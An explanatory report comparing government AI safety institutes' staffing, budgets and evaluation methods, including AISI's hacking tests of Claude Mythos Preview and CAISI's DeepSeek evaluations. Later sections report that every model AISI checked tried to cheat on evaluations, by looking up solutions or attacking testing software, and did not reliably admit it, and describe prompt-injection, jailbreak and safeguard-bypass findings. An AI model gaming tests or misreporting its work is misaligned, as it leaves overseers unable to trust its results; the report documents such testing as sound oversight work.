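The Office has nevertheless attracted some strong people. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. AISI therefore competes with the Office for some of the same people, and it offers higher pay and less paperwork.

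### How many of them are technical?

Before the August powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. She said that over 40 worked in the safety unit and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Politico counted 37 in late July. So the unit that oversees OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their Chinese rivals probably has 20 to 40 technical staff. AISI told Transformer that about 90 of its roughly 250 employees were technical in August 2025.

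The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had a total of 71 staff in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. They will have about 110 if the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves. Voss argued in 2024 that the two units needed at least 200. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, but these are probably the posts planned for 2027, not investigators who had already arrived.

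The EU AI Office has fallen short of its hiring plans before. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. Several months into 2026, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen put the number at only "more than 140". The published totals do not show how much of the shortfall was due to slow hiring rather than departures.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team had a larger staff, including people with years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office has to learn to run investigations while working out how to test technology that changes every few months.

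### Buying tests from outside

The Office has tried to make up for its small size with contractors. A €9.08 million tender offered six contracts for technical help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The LessWrong forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the weapons and loss-of-control contracts at €1.8 million each and the cyber contract at €2 million.

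The research non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it is to give the Office threat models (descriptions of how an attacker might use AI), benchmarks for those scenarios, and assessments of frontier models. The consultancy Technopolis announced in February 2026 that it was working on the effects on society.

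Contracting gives the Office specialists it could not recruit at €5,000 a month. But its own staff still have to decide what to ask for, judge whether a contractor's test is any good and defend the result against a company's lawyers. Few firms are suitable, and many of them work for the developers. When the Commission appoints experts for a formal evaluation, it has to consider their contracts with any model developer over at least the previous 12 months, a check that the best-qualified candidates may well fail.

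A separate scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and the Commission can appoint its members as evaluators without a new selection process. The Office can also call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for cyber questions, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The Commission has no intelligence service, so it depends on member states for secret information about who might misuse a model. Neither the panel nor ENISA can replace the support that AISI gets from GCHQ in this area.

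The most demanding duties in the Act rest on companies' own declarations. In November 2026, an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, whose signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called on the EU to build the capacity to check them. Without enough testers, the Commission could punish a company for failing to send a document but be unable to tell whether the documents it received were true.

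### Institutes inside universities and research bodies

Other governments have avoided some of these hiring problems by putting their institutes outside the civil service. None of the institutes in the rest of this comparison can fine a developer, so they depend on cooperation, as AISI does.

In May 2024, Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre already had researchers, offices and a director, as well as S$50 million of public money committed in 2022 for research on trustworthy technology in general. The university can hire foreigners on academic contracts, and professors can do government work without giving up their academic careers.

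South Korea put its AI Safety Institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body. The government opened it in November 2024 in the Pangyo technology district near Seoul, with a professor, Kim Myung-joo, as director and a plan for about 30 staff. Its recruits are employees of a research institute, not officials who rotate between ministries.

Pay can be more flexible in both arrangements, but the host has to find the money, which Britain's Alan Turing Institute has not managed to do on AISI's scale. The greater drawback is distance from government. A university laboratory is poorly suited to keeping classified information about a bioweapons programme, and its staff can't easily take a worrying result to a minister. Singapore partly deals with this by leaving policy and much of the practical testing to its digital regulator, the Infocomm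 Media Development Authority.

South Korea's institute has an advantage over AISI and CAISI because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute by name. The act allows the science minister to run one but does not require it. A later minister who wanted to change the institute's purpose would still have to find a way around the law.

### Officials on loan in Japan

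Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024, about two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced it. The government set it up this quickly by placing it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body under the economy ministry, and drawing on other ministries and research agencies. The institute's first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance company Sompo Japan.

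Borrowing officials from ministries is quick, and it gives every ministry a reason to pay attention. An official from the health ministry can explain what hospitals need from a test and later take the results back to the ministry. But borrowed officials usually keep the pay and career path of their home ministry, so borrowing does little to attract researchers from AI companies. Japanese ministries also move their officials every few years, so an institute staffed this way may lose people just as they become good at the work. Its partners will also tend to lend generalists and keep their best engineers.

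The design suits a body whose main job is to agree guidance across government better than one that has to find new ways of breaking a model's safeguards.

### Networks of existing laboratories

France went furthest to avoid creating a new organisation. Its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) began in January 2025 without a separate legal identity. It brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly.

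INESIA relies on existing French public bodies. This gives it better access to secrets than a university could have, since the cybersecurity agency already handles classified threats. LNE has long experience of testing products, and Inria has researchers. But all of these bodies have other work. If the cybersecurity agency faces a major attack on French hospitals, its AI testers may have to help respond, and INESIA's coordinators have no large staff to replace them. France also has limited authority over the biggest models, because the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for overseeing them.

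India announced a similar arrangement in January 2025, in which a hub in the government's IndiaAI Mission coordinates projects at universities and other institutions. Ministers approved the mission in 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore over five years, of which roughly ₹20 crore (0.2%, or about $2.4 million) was for "safe and trusted AI". That money has to pay for more than the institute. It can support useful academic work on subjects such as bias in Indian languages, which American companies may neglect, but it could not pay for a standing team to test every frontier model.

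Canada combines a small government office with research done elsewhere. It launched its institute in November 2024, inside the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that ministers and officials consider important. CIFAR, a research charity based in Toronto, funds academics who propose their own. Canada has some of the world's best-known AI researchers, and few of them would leave a university chair for a government job, so funding them at their universities is sensible. But grants give the government less control over what gets done and when, since a professor with a three-year grant isn't obliged to drop other work when a company is about to release a model.

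### Australia's late start

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after Britain and the United States, and planned to open it in early 2026. The institute has a more conventional design, as a team inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and A$29.9 million in funding. It is meant to test and monitor advanced AI and advise existing regulators, who keep their own powers.

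A team inside a department can easily brief ministers and, with the right clearances, work with the intelligence agencies. However, this arrangement means Australia has to recruit scarce researchers as public servants, which Singapore and South Korea avoided. The Australian team can use methods and software that AISI has already published, so it needs fewer people to build tests from scratch, but it still needs enough good researchers to recognise when a borrowed test no longer works.

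### The bodies side by side

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Staff, where known | Budget, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission, DG CONNECT | Commission decision (January 2024); AI Act (2024) | More than 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units (2026) | €46.5 million, a think tank's figure (2025) |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation (May 2024) | — | S$50 million for the whole host centre (2022) |
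| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | About 30 planned (2024) | — |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision (February 2024) | — | — |
| INESIA, France | Four existing bodies, steered by two government offices | Government decision (January 2025) | Staff of the member bodies | — |
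| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission and partner institutions | Government decision (January 2025) | — | About ₹20 crore for all "safe and trusted AI" work (2024) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department, with the National Research Council and CIFAR | Government decision (November 2024) | — | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision (November 2025) | — | A$29.9 million (2025) |

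## How many people and how much money does a mandate need?

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that all seventeen of CAISI's assigned tasks would cost $84 million a year. Congress gives CAISI about $10 million. The gap is large on any reasonable assumptions, but the $84 million depends heavily on guesses about staffing, and it is the cost of carrying out the tasks, which may or may not make anyone safer.

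### From taskings to posts

In 2026, IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and keep a small team in international standards bodies. It would have little time to help set up the warning centre for banks and utilities or to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million a year and could do everything on the list.

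The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the most that an ordinary federal employee in Washington could earn in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. The result is $351,360, or about $350,000 a post.

IFP gives a cost for each of four workstreams in the equipped version. Dividing these costs by $351,360 gives almost exactly whole numbers of posts, so IFP probably calculated each cost by multiplying a number of posts by that figure. The rest of the table applies IFP's published ratios for support staff and other costs.

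| Item | Cost ($ million) | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| **Four workstreams** | **52.0** | **148** |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 others | 5.2–8.7 | 15–25 |
| Other overhead, 10% of the above | 5.7–6.1 | |
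| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff and overhead | 6.3–6.7 | |
| Computing, 8% of staff and overhead | 5.0–5.3 | |
| **Total** | **74–79** | **163–173** |

The published figures therefore fall $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. IFP's accompanying spreadsheet may include items that the article does not describe. The article also describes the total inconsistently, as "at least" $84 million in the summary and "up to" $84 million in the appendix. For an estimate this rough, the gap matters less than the assumptions behind the 148 posts.

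### What drives the estimate

Every line in the table is proportional to both the number of posts and the salary, so if CAISI needs a quarter fewer people, the total falls by a quarter.

IFP set the staffing levels after talking to people at AI evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with those at bodies such as AISI. This is a sensible way to start, but people who run evaluations will tend to think that evaluations need plenty of staff. The comparison also weakens IFP's argument that $84 million is "on par with peer organizations". If IFP used those peers to check its staffing, a similar budget is not independent evidence that the amount is right.

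Nearly half of the 148 posts are for developing evaluations and standards. IFP plans to have these staff run the evaluations once they have built them. If new models soon make the evaluations obsolete, CAISI will have to keep these staff building new ones and find more people to run them.

The figure of about $5 million for computing may also be too low. An AI agent that spends hours attacking a simulated company network uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a quiz, and testers need to repeat each attempt many times.

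Other assumptions hold the cost down. IFP expects the energy and homeland security departments to share the work on weapons tests, and leaves most testing of general abilities to industry. It calls its staffing for research on backdoors and adversarial attacks conservative, because people outside government can do much of that work. Using a single salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, so the errors partly cancel out.

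IFP favours a larger CAISI, but its model is still useful because anyone who disagrees can change an assumption and work out a new total.

### What NIST would buy with $16 million

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration requested an increase of $16.053 million for CAISI, from a base of $11 million to a total of $27 million. The increase would pay for 34 posts, 30 of them in technical grades or managing technical programmes. The posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. None of the posts has biology in its title, although testing for biological threats is one of the stated purposes.

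The increase works out at about $472,000 a post, close to IFP's figure of about $456,000, which includes overhead, contracts and computing. But the two divide the money differently. NIST budgeted an average salary of about $146,000, three quarters of IFP's figure, and assumed its most senior researchers would be paid at the bottom of their pay band. Salaries and benefits account for only $5.1 million, or 32% of the increase. Research contracts and other outside services cost $5.7 million, and equipment and communications cost $3.8 million. NIST does not list computing separately, but those two categories probably include much of it.

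NIST also assumed that vacancies would leave it with the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year, which seems realistic because recruitment is slow.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) also gives a total of $28 million for CAISI, but it seems to count the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget as CAISI's. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a hearing on the request, lists $0.947 million of that increase as an adjustment to the base for all of NIST's AI work. The correct figure for CAISI is therefore $27 million.

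That is close to IFP's limited version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at hacking.

### What Congress has provided

| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Loan; period over |
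| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress has not decided |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Not passed |
| Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million a year | Amendment withdrawn |

The $10 million is a maximum, so CAISI could receive less. The explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, reserves "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI.

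The Technology Modernization Fund normally helps civilian agencies replace old computer systems. IFP arrives at a 2026 budget of $15 million for CAISI by spreading the fund's $10 million loan evenly over two years. The fund is a poor long-term source of money for a testing body. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund's managers have prioritized full repayment since May 2025, though they can make exceptions for urgent cybersecurity projects. Unless CAISI has found a replacement, its budget fell by about a third when fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September.

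Congress had not passed any regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 by the day before the year began, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding, which would keep CAISI at about $10 million a year.

House appropriators voted along party lines in May to approve their version of the bill that funds NIST, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested and $118.5 million less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in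 general terms. The $27 million remains a request until the two chambers agree.

The request would also give CAISI a larger share of NIST's budget, which would fall by 54%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Most of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen, but even excluding those projects, the budget would fall by 28%. Biotechnology would lose about a third of its funding, and CAISI may need help from NIST's biotechnology scientists to test whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

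H.R. 9363 would authorise up to $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The authorised amount is $7 million less than the administration requested. Obernolte told Kratsios in July that CAISI would need closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. He had proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million figure.

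IFP suggests that if Congress provides too little, the administration could move money from elsewhere in NIST or use a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations. Moving money within NIST would be harder if the administration gets the cuts it wants. Selling evaluations would show whether other agencies find them useful, but CAISI might neglect a danger that no agency would pay to study.

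### Britain's overlapping totals

The British government has provided much more. The taskforce started with £100 million in 2023. According to Mint, the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so it is almost certainly a multi-year settlement that includes the annual budget, and adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

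The New York Times report in The Indian Express gave a total of £360 million in May 2026, without saying what it covered. The initial £100 million and the £240 million add up to £340 million. The other £20 million may have come from a smaller award or a different way of counting. The report came out five months before the government announced £120 million in October, so the total probably doesn't include that money, even though adding it to the £240 million gives exactly £360 million.

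The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the additional £120 million in his October Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If all of it is new, the British government has committed between £460 million and £480 million since 2023.

AISI's money was part of a larger AI security package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for the separate AI Biosecurity Lab. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the whole package at more than £415 million, including a "cyber shield" and a centre for finding vulnerabilities. Counting all of it as AISI's budget would overstate AISI's increase more than threefold.

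AISI's annual budget depends on how many years the £120 million has to last, which neither techUK nor Professional Security reports. Spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget to about £106 million, and over four years to about £96 million. techUK had asked the government for more AISI funding and called the increase a "welcome win". As an industry body, it has good reasons to want a respected national testing institute, especially one that cannot block its members' products.

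None of these totals separates staff from computing and grants, but a rough upper limit for AISI's pay can be estimated from its staff numbers. If each of the roughly 250 employees it had in August 2025 earned the top salary of £145,000 a year, pay would total about £36 million. Most earn far less, so the actual figure is probably lower, even with pensions and payroll taxes included. That would leave about £30 million or more of the £66 million for computing, outside research, contractors and premises. This is a much larger share than IFP allows for non-pay spending, and it is consistent with NIST's plan to spend most of its increase on things other than pay.

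£66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI therefore gets about nine times CAISI's annual appropriation, or six times CAISI's 2026 budget with the loan included. The New York Times compared Britain's £360 million (about $480 million) with CAISI's $10 million a year, which makes the difference look 48-fold.

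### Would more money buy results?

IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet and less than an hour of the Pentagon's budget. This is good evidence that the United States can afford it, but not that the money would be well spent, because almost any small programme, useful or not, costs less than an hour of defence spending.

Its other comparison is weaker. IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave CAISI the same share of its government budget as Britain gives AISI, but the article does not show the calculation. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so AISI's £66 million would scale up to about $350 million. Either way, the cost of testing a model does not depend on the size of the country, so a small country has to spend a larger share of its budget to do the same tests.

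A better argument is that testers need to be in place before a dangerous model arrives. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI had access and released its findings within six days. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly assembled a group of agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, which is supposed to help protect critical infrastructure, still lacked access weeks later. A larger CAISI might have warned these agencies sooner, but it might not have been able to get CISA access to the model, because that depended on decisions by Anthropic and the government.

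NIST's target for 2027 is eight published reports on frontier models with the increase and four without it. By 2029 the targets rise to 12 and five. The first year's increase would therefore cost $4 million for each additional report, though it would also pay for private briefings and unpublished tests. The targets are easy to check, but NIST could meet them with thin reports. It would miss them completely if CAISI has stopped publishing, as ABC News reported in November.

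The main reason to doubt a jump to $84 million is that NIST has struggled to spend its existing budget. It received $51 million for all its AI work in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, and it had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. The federal job cuts that year probably explain much of this, and NIST planned to spend the remaining money in 2026. Still, a larger budget would not have helped while NIST could not fill the posts it had.

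AISI's technical team grew by about 35 people a year between May 2024 and June 2026, with strong political support and a simpler hiring process. At that pace, CAISI would need about three years to fill IFP's 148 posts, even if it already had 40 people.

The case for $27 million is much stronger than the case for $84 million or $100 million next year, because NIST has listed the posts and the reports, and the cost per post agrees with an outside estimate. Congress could plan for a larger CAISI and release the money as the center fills those posts. Committing the money for several years, as Britain seems to have done, would also help, because a researcher considering a four-year appointment has little reason to trust a budget that expires next week.

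## What does a government test of an AI model involve, and what has it found?

Government testers give an AI model difficult tasks, count how many it completes, and compare the score with those of earlier models and human experts. AISI's hacking test of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because AISI explained its method when it published the results on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Many of the evaluations that AISI and CAISI have published also test hacking, which is unusually easy to score because testers can check whether the model broke into the target.

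### Getting the model

Testing starts with the developer's permission, since access is voluntary in both Britain and the United States. The American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

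According to NIST, CAISI's current agreements also cover testing after release, work in classified facilities and participation by evaluators from other agencies. NIST's public summary doesn't include a minimum notice or testing period, or identify who decides what CAISI may publish. Those terms would be important if CAISI and a company disagreed over a bad result.

AISI doesn't say in its account of the Mythos Preview test how long its early access lasted. The work probably began before Anthropic's announcement, because the six days between the announcement and AISI's account would be very little time to run the tests, check them and write them up.

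According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI can itself switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous uses of a model. But its access varies between models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because researchers could not see all of the reasoning these models write before they act.

### Building the tasks

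Officials choose which risks to study long before a particular model arrives. AISI has standing teams for cyber-attacks, for chemistry and biology, and for the ways chatbots influence people, among others. Its cyber team has tested models since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a computer system.

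AISI now has 96 of these challenges, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience.

Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete them. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

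CAISI's main hacking test has 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI also built PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

### Running the test and checking the answers

The testers run the model as an agent, connecting it to software that lets it enter commands, read the results and try again. They also cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. For Mythos Preview, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels of challenge, 50 million on the two harder ones and 100 million on the ranges.

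The token cap can change the result. Mythos Preview was still getting further on the ranges as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A model that fails may therefore lack the ability or may only have run out of tokens, and a determined attacker could pay for more.

AISI gave Mythos Preview an average of five attempts at each challenge and ten at The Last Ones, because a model can fail a task once and succeed the next time.

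Staff then have to check how the model got its answers. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some runs, for instance by looking up solutions online or attacking the testing software instead of the intended target. The Decoder reported rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked.

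AISI's staff read the transcripts behind all of its published capability results to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. As far as they know, it has not, though they may have missed some cheating.

AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can usually complete. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that faster rate, the tasks would become nearly six times as long in a year, instead of nearly three times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better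 than even the faster trend predicted.

Finally, AISI reports its findings to the developer and publishes some of them. For Mythos Preview, it published the scores, the number of attempts, the token limits, and advice for organisations that might have to defend themselves against such a model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview completed expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

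Ten attempts is a small sample, so with three successes the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is stronger evidence of progress because it draws on all ten attempts, including the failures.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

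A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a government report on a model can go out of date even if the model's name doesn't change.

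AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The test ranges had no security staff trying to stop the model, and it was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended target.

Even so, the test was useful to governments. Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release, but that claim could also help promote the model. AISI had no model to sell and had scores for earlier models on the same tasks, so it could confirm that the improvement was real.

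### How far behind are open models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it or see how people use it. If open models take six months to match the hacking ability of today's closed models, defenders have about six months to prepare.

AISI measured this delay in the summer of 2026 with two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used 70 of its 96 challenges, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months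 for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI trusts the challenge results more than the range results here because it has many more challenges than ranges. But only eight of the 70 challenges were at expert level, and the 2025 figures come from internal tests. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

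The result shows how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have now, so it also cannot predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview. If the jump in April 2026 was unusually large, catching up could take longer than seven months.

A full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs would not help if the model was incapable of a particular step.

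### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

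The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert an agent from the task its user had set. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

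Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report proved that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) picked out the phrase "adversary AI". The security results are good evidence against using those DeepSeek models for sensitive work, but they are not evidence about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models.

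In May 2026 CAISI published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%.

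CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier because it was roughly as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

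DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models released only two months earlier. Readers may suspect that CAISI picked tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, especially since Lutnick had presented the first evaluation as a national victory. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark to rule out a faulty set-up.

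This is a good answer to the charge of picking tests after seeing the scores, but the result still depends heavily on a few of them. On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within five percentage points of Opus 4.6, and it was ahead on four. It fell well behind on the other three:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
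| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI gives each subject equal weight, and the published results include only one benchmark each for hacking and abstract reasoning. Those two benchmarks and PortBench would therefore make up half of a score based on those results. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench or the version of ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning benchmark, that CAISI used, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

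There is still a reasonable case for relying on the private tests. V4 Pro did worse on questions it had never seen, as would be expected if it had learned the answers to public benchmarks. It may also be weaker at long practical tasks, which would matter just as much to someone using it. AISI's results fit the second explanation. On The Last Ones, AISI's long simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4 Pro could therefore be two months behind judging by DeepSeek's benchmarks, five by AISI's short challenges, eight by CAISI's combined score, or more than seven by The Last Ones.

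Cost findings depend just as much on which models are compared. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model. In 2026 it found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, which is some evidence that it publishes results its political leaders would not have chosen. But it had excluded American models that cost much more per token, which left only the small GPT-5.4 mini to compare with DeepSeek's model. AISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the Opus models and found that Opus was far more expensive.

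### Getting past the safeguards

AISI's red team has got past the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, but the safeguards are improving. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that AISI was taking longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a way around a model's safety rules. Protection also varied between companies.

Some safeguards are still better than others. In June 2026 Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, although people could get some forbidden information from it in specific circumstances. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every bypass, so it tries to make bypasses either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect misuse quickly. If Anthropic is right, AISI will keep finding ways past every model's safeguards, and the useful figures will be how long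 each bypass took to find and how much it unlocked.

### Have tests changed a release?

Governments have delayed or interrupted the release of models. In the clearest case, which did not start with a government test, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026).

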